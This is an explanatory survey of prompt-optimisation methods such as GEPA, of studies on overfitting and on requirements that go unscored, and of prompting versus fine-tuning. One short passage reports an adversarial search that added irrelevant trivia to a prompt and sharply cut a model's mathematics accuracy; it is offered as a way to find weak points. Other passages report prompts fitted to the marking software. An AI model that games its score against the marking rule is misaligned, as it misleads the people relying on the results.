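Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from the observation that a rollout produces a lot of useful text, such as the model's reasoning, the results of its searches and any error messages. Reducing all this to one number wastes most of it. Their optimiser, GEPA, passes the text to a second language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. Each round has five steps:

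1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run it on a few training tasks, three in the developers' experiments, and record the text, the scores and any written feedback from the scoring software.
3. Ask the reflection model to diagnose the failures and write a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks and discard it unless the score rises.
5. If it survives, score it on every validation task and add it to the pool.

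When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. In a program with several steps, it works on each step's prompt in turn, one per round.

The first step determines where the search goes. Suppose a company wants to rewrite customers' requests so that it can send them to an outside model without revealing private details. After a few rounds, the pool contains three prompts, with these scores on four validation tasks:

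| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

A simple optimiser would always edit B, which has the best average. GEPA instead lists the best prompts for each task: A for task 1, B and C for task 2, and B for tasks 3 and 4. It drops C because B does at least as well on every task. It keeps A, despite its having the lowest average, because no other prompt does as well on task 1. A and B form the Pareto set, in which no prompt is at least as good as another on every task and better on some. GEPA then picks the prompt to edit at random, weighting each by the number of tasks it is best on, so A has a 1 in 4 chance and B has 3 in 4.

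Suppose GEPA draws A and runs it on three training requests, which score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The feedback shows that two of the rewritten requests still contained people's names, so the reflection model adds a rule to replace names with roles, such as "my manager". The new prompt, D, scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 on the same requests. The total rises from 1.2 to 1.8, so D goes on to validation, where it scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, an average of about 0.63. D matches or beats A on every validation task, so it displaces A. D now leads on tasks 1 and 3 and B on tasks 2 and 4, so they are equally likely to be drawn next. If the budget ended here, GEPA would return B.

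This round took ten rollouts: three for A, three for D and four for validation. With 300 validation tasks, an accepted edit would take 306 rollouts and a rejected one 6. Most of GEPA's rollouts therefore go to validating prompts.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Drawing prompts from the Pareto set raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always edited the highest-scoring prompt and 5.1 when it kept the top four.

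### What GEPA's developers found

The main experiments compared GEPA with MIPROv2 on six tasks and two models. On Qwen3 8B, the developers also tried GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. HotpotQA asks questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires finding all the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests exact instructions about the output, and PUPA tests the kind of privacy rewriting in the example above. AIME and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems. The test scores, in per cent, were:

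| Task | Qwen3 8B, start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
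| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task with a similar number of rollouts, leading by an average of about 7 points on each model. The paper's abstract reports a lead of over 10%, but its example is AIME on Qwen3 8B, where MIPROv2 made the model worse. GEPA raised the model's score there by 4.7 points. The AIME test has 30 problems, each asked five times, so that gain is between one and two problems.

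GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average, though GRPO scored higher on AIME. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, which is 3.4 to 13 times fewer. The developers' headline figure of up to 35 times fewer is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to reach its best IFBench prompt, and a user would not know at that point that the search would find nothing better.

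The results are good evidence that GEPA learns more than reinforcement learning from a few thousand rollouts, at least on a small model, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can achieve with a larger budget. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so its training had probably not got far. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They trained with LoRA, but also tried updating all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap.

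GEPA's largest gains came on HotpotQA, apparently because its prompts gave the model information it needed about the program around it. The starting prompt for the second search did not mention that the program had already searched for the original question. GEPA's version explained this and told the model to look for what was still missing, such as the album when the first search had found only the song. GEPA inferred this information from the program's failures.

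The prompts also worked on another model. Those optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, while prompts that MIPROv2 optimised directly for GPT-4.1 mini raised it by only 5.6.

### What later tests found

Kassianik and colleagues, mostly at Cisco, reran GEPA while testing their own competing system. They used the released code with a newer reflection model, Claude Opus 4.6, and repeated each of 18 combinations of task and model three times. GEPA beat the starting prompt in all 18, by 14 points on average. This is good support for the basic claim, since the team had no reason to favour GEPA. But the gains varied widely. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini gained 30 points and GPT-5.4 mini gained less than 1. On AIME, GPT-4.1 mini gained 1.6 points, compared with 10 in the original paper.

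Much depends on the quality of the starting prompt. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, ran several optimisers on seven tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started once from deliberately poor prompts, one of which told the model to refuse to answer, and once from prompts like those a competent practitioner might draft. Each task had 70 training examples, 30 validation examples and 500 test examples. The average test scores were:

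| Starting prompts | Before | MIPROv2 | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor | 31.1 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Competent | 62.6 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 75.9 |

GEPA gained 40 points starting from the poor prompts and 8.5 starting from the competent ones, but its final scores were almost the same. Writing a competent prompt by hand would have achieved about four fifths of the larger gain. Reports of very large improvements should therefore include the starting prompt. GEPA's ability to recover from a bad start is still useful, and MIPROv2 largely lacked it in this test.

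ESPO is the team's own optimiser. It analyses all the training errors at once, where GEPA uses a few at a time, and generates four kinds of rewrite, one of which shortens the prompt. To choose among them, it resamples the 30 validation examples 20 times and picks the prompt that scores highest most often. From the poor start, it beat GEPA by 3.8 points with prompts about half as long, and from the competent one it beat GEPA by 4.8 points. The lead from the poor start held when Liu and colleagues repeated the search with three random seeds. It is unclear which part of the method accounts for the improvement. Adding any one part to GEPA raised the average over the seven tasks by 1.5 to 2.3 points, but the team ran each of these versions only once.

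GEPA may fail to improve even a one-line prompt. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, started DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B with one-line prompts and used GEPA to search for better ones. They ran the whole Qwen experiment twice and treat the second run as the main one. On 250 competition mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy by 5.6 points for DeepSeek and 7.6 for Qwen, and both gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On 500 HotpotQA questions, it lowered DeepSeek's score by 0.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and kept Qwen's original prompt.

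This is compatible with the 20-point gain that GEPA's developers reported for HotpotQA on Qwen3 8B. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the relevant articles in the prompt, so the models did not need to search, and the one-line prompt already scored 0.82 out of 1. A longer, human-written prompt lowered both models' scores by more than 2 points. On the mathematics problems, GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek specified exact values instead of decimals and a format for multiple-choice answers. Some of the gain therefore came from fitting answers to the marking software, which is useful only if the user wants answers in that form.

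Singh (2026) reports the worst result for GEPA in *MAGE*, using GPT-4o mini on hard arithmetic problems, 30 for training and 50 for testing. Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy was 62.4% with the starting prompt, 68.0% with a standard request for step-by-step reasoning and 70.0% with a fixed prompt for reasoning about mathematics. GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%, and those from Singh's own optimiser, also called MAGE, scored 46.4%. MIPROv2 also failed to help, scoring 71.1% before its search and 68.9% after.

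The study is weak evidence that GEPA halves accuracy. Singh wrote his own version of GEPA instead of using the released code. The same starting prompt scored 33% on the training problems and 62% on the test problems, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty or in how the software marked them. One table also contains percentages that are impossible with 30 questions, as the paper notes. On a set of logic problems, GEPA did as well as OPRO, which kept the starting prompt. The fixed reasoning prompts are still a useful comparison because they needed no search.

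### When the prompt is not the problem

Some programs fail in ways that no prompt can fix. Kassianik and colleagues built FAPO to handle these failures. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the program, trace each failure to a step and propose a change. A second agent checks the change for rule-breaking and leaked test data. FAPO tries new prompts first and alters the program only if something other than the prompts seems to be causing the failures.

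FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. Most of that lead comes from the six comparisons in which FAPO changed the program, where it led by an average of 33.8 points. In the other 12, where it changed only prompts, FAPO won nine and led by 4.3 points on average. On HoVer, the program changes added one or two more rounds of searching. On IFBench, they added ordinary code that enforced the output rules after the model had answered, so the higher scores there do not mean that the model followed instructions better.

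These results also varied a lot between runs, because FAPO did not always find a useful change. Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 62% on IFBench over three runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points. GEPA could not change the program, so the comparison does not establish which system searches better. It does suggest that a team should check whether the right information reaches the model before running thousands of rollouts to improve the wording.

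### Requirements outside the score

A prompt usually contains requirements that the scoring rule ignores. It may ask for a particular format or for sources, while the software scores only whether the answer is right. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether optimisers sacrifice such requirements. They preregistered their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs.

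The experiment used three optimisers: GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. TextGrad has a language model criticise outputs and revises the prompt accordingly. All three could change only the instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions. Each optimiser ran three times on each of three tasks: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and IFEval (following exact instructions). Each of the 27 runs was limited to 500 calls to the answering model.

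For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt told the model to reply with a single JSON object, a structured format that software can read, and nothing else. It had to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the text did not contain the answer, and keep answers to 20 words. On HotpotQA it also had to cite only articles that it had been given. The optimisers saw only a score for correct answers. Afterwards, ordinary code checked every requirement on each test question and computed

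$$\text{net regression} = \frac{\text{new violations} - \text{repaired violations}}{\text{test questions}}$$

The four hypotheses fared as follows:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Each optimiser makes at least one requirement worse | Supported, but substantially only on HotpotQA |
| New violations exceed the variation between two runs of the same prompt | Supported in all 36 comparisons on HotpotQA, 4 of 27 on SQuAD 2.0 and 6 of 81 on IFEval |
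| A simple safeguard halves new violations and costs at most one point of accuracy | Not supported |
| Violations concentrate where the optimiser has deleted the requirement (exploratory) | Not supported: the key phrase survived in 61 of 63 cases |

On SQuAD 2.0, the share of correct answers rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, and the model also got better at recognising unanswerable questions. IFEval scores barely changed from 91%.

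The HotpotQA results looked alarming, with net regression in citations of up to 41.6 points. But violations of the citation, length and "UNANSWERABLE" rules rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim looked for it in an analysis they had not preregistered. The new prompts had led the model to reason in writing before giving the JSON object. The experiment cut every reply off at 200 tokens, so many replies ended before the answer appeared, and the rules counted a missing answer as a violation of every requirement. Han and Kim then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

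| HotpotQA | Token limit | Start | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Replies with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

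With a high enough token limit, the new prompts gave more correct answers and slightly better citations. MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimiser to the strongest, so the ranking depended on the token limit. The format problem remained, with reasoning before the JSON object in between 26% and 62% of replies, compared with 3% for the starting prompt. Software that expects only JSON would reject those replies.

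The optimisers seem to have found prompts that restore chain-of-thought reasoning, which the demand for JSON alone had probably suppressed. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

Neither safeguard worked well. The first rejected any new prompt that did worse on a requirement in validation examples. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates and returned the starting prompt every time. The second gave a score of zero to any reply that broke a rule, which lowered GEPA's accuracy by 6 points and TextGrad's by 14. It also led MIPROv2 to return its starting prompt in all six runs on the two question-answering tasks. The starting prompt was part of the problem, since more than 90% of its replies broke the strict format rule, usually because the model wrapped the JSON in code-block markers that software can easily remove.

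Han and Kim tested one answering model, and each run explored at most ten prompts. They could not reliably have detected regressions smaller than about 15 points, so optimisers may still cause smaller losses in citations or caution. Their study does show that a team should optimise under the token limit it will use and report how many replies its software cannot read.

A search can also look for wording that lowers accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it favoured prompts that caused wrong answers without contradicting the task. The search added trivia about honey and dolphins, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. A team could use such a search to find weak points in a prompt before users do.

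### How overfitting shows

An optimiser overfits when its prompt suits the development examples better than new ones. The clearest sign is a validation gain that shrinks or disappears on new examples. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured this by testing on topics excluded from both training and validation. Their agent searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The optimiser, GEPA, had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 240 rollouts, and the test used 500 tasks on 254 of these excluded topics. Language-model judges scored the reports from 0 to 1, mainly on whether the citations supported the claims.

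The table compares that search with the eight main searches by Giummarra and colleagues. They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that accompanies the prompt. Gains are in points out of 100.

| Search | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, research agent | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| GEPA, DeepSeek, HotpotQA | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| GEPA, Qwen, HotpotQA | 0 | 0 |
| GEPA, DeepSeek, mathematics | 6.0 | 5.6 |
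| GEPA, Qwen, mathematics | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek, HotpotQA | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, Qwen, HotpotQA | 15.6 | −3.2 |
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek, mathematics | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, Qwen, mathematics | 6.0 | 3.6 |

For GEPA on DeepSeek and Qwen, the validation score also gave credit for format and completed calls, so those rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, three searches that each gained 6 points on validation gained 5.6, 3.6 and 0.4 on the test, and the search with the second-largest validation gain lost points on the test. The size of a validation gain is therefore a poor guide to the improvement a user will get. Some of the shrinkage between validation and test is the usual effect of picking the highest of several noisy scores.

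The prompt can also look overfitted. Nearly half the words in the research agent's best prompt were answers to training questions. GEPA encourages this by instructing the reflection model to include "all niche and domain specific factual information" about the task. Lumer and colleagues tested whether these answers explained the gap between validation and test. When they ran the prompt on those same training questions, the answers did not increase the reward. They concluded that the gap came from choosing among prompts using only 24 examples and a noisy judge. Finding such answers in a prompt is therefore a reason to test further, but deleting them would not necessarily close the gap.

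The remaining 7.9-point gain was real, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 10.7, and three searches with different random seeds averaged a gain of 10.7 points. While 287 reports improved, 147 got worse. A shorter version of the prompt, which the researchers wrote by hand using the rules GEPA had found, achieved most of the gain. Teams can likewise treat the optimised prompt as a draft, keep its general rules and test the result again.

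Detailed feedback may also reduce overfitting. When Lumer and colleagues replaced separate comments on each aspect of the citations with a single number, the optimised prompts did worse than the original prompt on new topics. They ran each version only twice, so this result needs repeating.

### When automatic search pays

Search is most promising when the model lacks information that its failures can reveal, such as how a program uses the model's output or which conventions an expert follows. In one test by Kassianik and colleagues, models assigned software vulnerabilities to standard categories. FAPO's prompts explained conventions used by the US National Vulnerability Database, and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.1% for GPT-5 and from 63.9% to 71.0% for a smaller security model. If the model already has what it needs, as on HotpotQA with the articles supplied, a search may only make the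 prompt longer. For Qwen, GEPA's mathematics prompt raised total tokens per answer by 63%, though the answers arrived sooner.

A sensible first step is to write a competent prompt and, if the model does not reason by default, to try a version that asks for reasoning. If these fail in ways the scoring software can describe, a search is worth trying. The score should cover every requirement that matters, and performance on a separate test set should determine whether to keep the result.

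Overfitting does no harm if the development tasks are the only ones that matter. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write fast code for a specialised chip, with the programs they wanted written as both the training and validation tasks. GPT-4o's code used an average of 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity when the model could only revise its own attempts, and 31% with GEPA.

The searches are fairly cheap. GEPA cost $86 for all six tasks on GPT-4.1 mini, and ESPO cost between $10 and $26 per task on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Labelling a few hundred examples will cost many teams more, but they would need most of those examples even to test a handwritten prompt.

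## Choosing between a better prompt and fine-tuning

A prompt search needs a few hundred labelled examples, which a team could instead use to fine-tune the model. The better choice depends on what the model gets wrong, how often the task will run and whether the team can train the model at all.

| | Favours a better prompt | Favours fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Up to a few hundred | Thousands |
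| What the model lacks | Facts, or a format that is easy to describe | A skill, or a style that is easier to show than to describe |
| How often the task runs | Rarely, or with instructions that change | Very often, with the same long instructions |
| Access to the weights | None | An open-weight model or a training service |
| Remaining life of the model | Months | Years |

These are rules of thumb, and the evidence for them is uneven. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while the prompted models got worse. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples in the prompt to 73% with 512. Both studies used small models, so the point at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting may be different for larger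 ones. But a team with thousands of examples can't assume that putting them all in the prompt will help.

Facts usually belong in the prompt, where people can correct them without retraining the model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that supervised fine-tuning has more effect on how confidently a model answers than on which facts it stores, and that using it to teach new facts makes the model hallucinate more.

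Access to the weights is becoming harder to get from some companies. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and its existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, for example, shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. A team can keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes. A team can also reuse the text of a prompt on a new model, but has to retest it.

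### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning can save money by making a long prompt unnecessary. If it costs $F$, saves $s$ per call in prompt tokens and adds $e$ per call in serving costs, it breaks even after

$$N = \frac{F}{s - e}$$

calls. Suppose the prompt contains 3,000 tokens of instructions and examples that a fine-tuned model would not need, at $1 per million tokens. They cost $0.003 a call, so a $300 fine-tune breaks even at 100,000 calls if serving costs stay the same. Over a 16-month model life, that is about 200 calls a day.

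Caching can change the answer when every prompt begins with the same text, because the server can process that text once and reuse the result. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that caching a large fixed set of examples cut costs by up to a factor of ten. At that discount, the 3,000 tokens cost only $0.0003 a call, and the break-even point rises to a million calls. If the fine-tuned model also costs $0.0002 more per call to serve, the break-even point rises to three million calls, and at $0.0003 more, fine-tuning never pays for itself. The $300 also excludes the cost of labelling, testing and repeating the work when the model changes. Caching helps much less if the software picks different examples for each question.

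A team can also shorten the prompt without training. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), a short summary of the lessons from many examples worked as well as the examples, or better. If a summary cuts the 3,000 tokens to 500, the team gets five sixths of the saving.

### Comparing the two fairly

The best-known comparison dates from 2023. Google had fine-tuned its PaLM 2 model for medicine, and the result, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, reached 90.2% with GPT-4 and no further training. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

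1. For each new question, software finds the five most similar questions in a labelled training set and puts them in the prompt.
2. Each example comes with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote in advance. The software discards any reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

The written reasoning added about 3.4 points, and the other two parts about 2.2 each. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions in each of their nine medical datasets until the end. The average score was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had probably not overfitted the prompt.

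Medprompt's success shows that a strong general model with a good prompt can beat a specialist built on another model. It is often taken to show that prompting beats fine-tuning, but it can't show that, because Medprompt used GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 was built on PaLM 2. With five fixed examples and no other help, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, below Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 also relied on elaborate prompts, with up to 44 calls per question, and Medprompt needed a labelled training set, just as fine-tuning does.

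A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning uses the same model and data for both. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with artificial languages, which are sets of strings defined by grammar rules. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or as training data, and checked whether each model then assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones. Each method used its best settings. Fine-tuning was better at recognising new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on other languages. Results varied much more between models with prompting than with fine-tuning.

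Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies to unequal conditions, such as a larger model for one method or a single pass of fine-tuning. But the languages in their own experiment have no meaning, so it tests how well models pick up patterns, not how well they use facts.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could use facts given in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The model received the same text either way, then answered questions that required a simple inference. In one dataset, a sentence might state that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the test asked who directed that film. The model was almost always right when the sentences were in its prompt and almost always wrong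 after fine-tuning on them.

The score was near zero partly because the test's wrong options included names that the model had learned to produce as answers during training, and it always chose one of those. The gap was smaller for made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to work out that glon are less dangerous than femp. It was large again for syllogisms, which combine two statements into a conclusion.

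The most realistic test used 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories, with invented words replacing the real ones. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. The prompt still worked better overall, although it held only about an eighth of the articles. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the articles.

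Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by putting the training documents in the model's prompt, asking it to write out what followed from them, and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat putting the documents in the prompt. This method takes more computing during training, but later calls no longer need the documents. The main experiments used one model from 2024, so a team should check that its own model benefits before relying on the method.

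These results are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model the pattern of its training examples thoroughly, while a model can combine facts more flexibly when they are in its prompt.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a statistical test for choosing between the two. It measures how much each method raises the probability of the correct answer on new questions, in bits:

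$$\text{gain} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{with the data}}}{p_{\text{without it}}}$$

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% unaided, 40% with the data in its prompt and 80% after fine-tuning, the prompt gains one bit and fine-tuning gains two. The test compares the gains question by question and stops when the evidence is strong enough. It picked the better method in 97% of 64,000 trials, but the only language model in those trials was GPT-2, from 2019. The test also doesn't account for cost, so a team would have to weigh that separately.

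### Doing both

A team can also optimise the prompt and the weights together. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tried this in DSPy with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt optimiser chose few-shot examples from the model's own successful attempts, and fine-tuning trained the model on such attempts. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The two right-hand columns give the best result from two prompt-only methods and the best from three combinations of prompt optimisation and fine-tuning.

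| Task | Model | Start | Fine-tuning once | Best prompt-only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mistral 7B | 17.2 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 37.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 13.2 | 12.2 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 31.6 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 40.3 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 24.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 72.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 78.9 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
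| | Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | not possible | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 48.0 | 37.3 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

A combination of prompt optimisation and fine-tuning came first in seven of the nine cases, but its average lead over the best prompt-only method was about 1.6 points. Choosing the best of three combinations after seeing the test scores also makes them look better than they are. The full recipe, which optimises the prompt, fine-tunes and then optimises the prompt again, beat two rounds of prompt optimisation in only five cases. Fine-tuning did poorly alone partly because weak models produced few good attempts to learn from, so the study provides little evidence about fine-tuning on human-labelled examples.

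The evidence for combining prompt search with reinforcement learning is stronger. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between reinforcement learning and GEPA, a prompt search method that had beaten reinforcement learning in its developers' own tests. GEPA writes several prompts for the current model, reinforcement learning updates the weights for six steps using those prompts, and the cycle repeats. On a hard version of HoVer, Qwen3-8B scored 21.2% with the new prompts and new weights together, 11.6% with only the new weights and 10.6% with only the new prompts.

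The 11.6% probably understates what reinforcement learning can do, because training had adapted those weights to the new prompts. For a fairer comparison, Tiwari and colleagues trained another copy by reinforcement learning alone and fitted curves to the scores. The curves levelled off at 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone and 25.0% for the combination. On mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from training the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. The starting model for that task followed instructions poorly, which may be why better prompts hardly helped.

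A better prompt can help reinforcement learning get started. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they all fail, as *P^2O* (2026), another joint method, explains. In a path-finding task that the model almost never solved, reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps, while Tiwari and colleagues' combination began to improve after about 50. With GEPA's early prompts, the model solved only a few problems, but those successes gave it rewards to learn from.

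Fine-tuning can also make a model better at using its prompt. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on questions it could answer only from a supplied document. The model's score for following instructions on IFBench rose from 57.7 to 71.7, while its score for recalling facts fell from 20.9 to 18.7. If users will later add new examples to the prompt, the choice of examples used in training matters. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), a model trained with randomly chosen examples in the prompt gained little from relevant ones. Training only with very similar examples led the model to copy their labels, and training with a contrasting set avoided both problems.

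### Does fine-tuning only bring out what is already there?

If a model already has the ability a team needs, a good prompt or a small amount of training should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis".

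To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they called LIMA, on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. Most came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial systems, and rated LIMA's as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 58% against Google's Bard. LIMA also beat a copy of the LLaMA model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

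In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues went further and did no training. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three examples in the style of a helpful assistant. With it, pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the versions their developers had post-trained for conversation.

Lin and colleagues also measured directly what post-training had changed. They took answers from a post-trained Llama 2 model and checked which token the pretrained model would have picked at each position. The pretrained model's first choice was the same 77.7% of the time, and the chosen token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "Thank".

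This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but they might still give different answers. At every step, the pretrained model was given the text the post-trained model had already written. A single different token near the start, such as "cannot", can turn an answer into a refusal, and the remaining tokens may then be easy for either model to predict.

URIAL's success was also narrower than it first appeared. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on more models and found that it matched post-training only on the two that Lin and colleagues had reported. URIAL did much worse on the second turn of a conversation, possibly because its examples show only one turn. The study also found that pretrained models could follow instructions without URIAL with the right sampling settings, which supports the idea that much of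 the ability was already there.

The most serious problem with the LIMA evidence is that it relies on people's preferences, which do not measure accuracy. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. The second was far more accurate at mathematics, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers even though many were wrong. A team that needs correct answers should therefore train on examples of the task and measure accuracy. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than style.

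Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of the word "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity, the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

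The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of added weights, so one can compare the sizes of all three in bits. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised accuracy on GSM8K from under 30% to 72.2%. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of medium length, and added weights among the longest.

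Other results fit the hypothesis less well. The pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K, and only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training therefore made the ability easier to reach and raised the highest score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the improvement.

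The measure also has no limit on running time. A very short program could have a model invent problems, practise on them for weeks and train on its successes, and many people would say the model had learned something new. A short program therefore shows that developers need to add little information, but not that the model already had the ability.

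## Fine-tuning on examples: data and settings

To run a supervised fine-tune, a team collects and filters examples, decides whether to train all the weights or use LoRA, chooses a few settings, watches the loss and tests the result. Research since 2025 has made the settings fairly predictable, but choosing the examples is still mostly trial and error.

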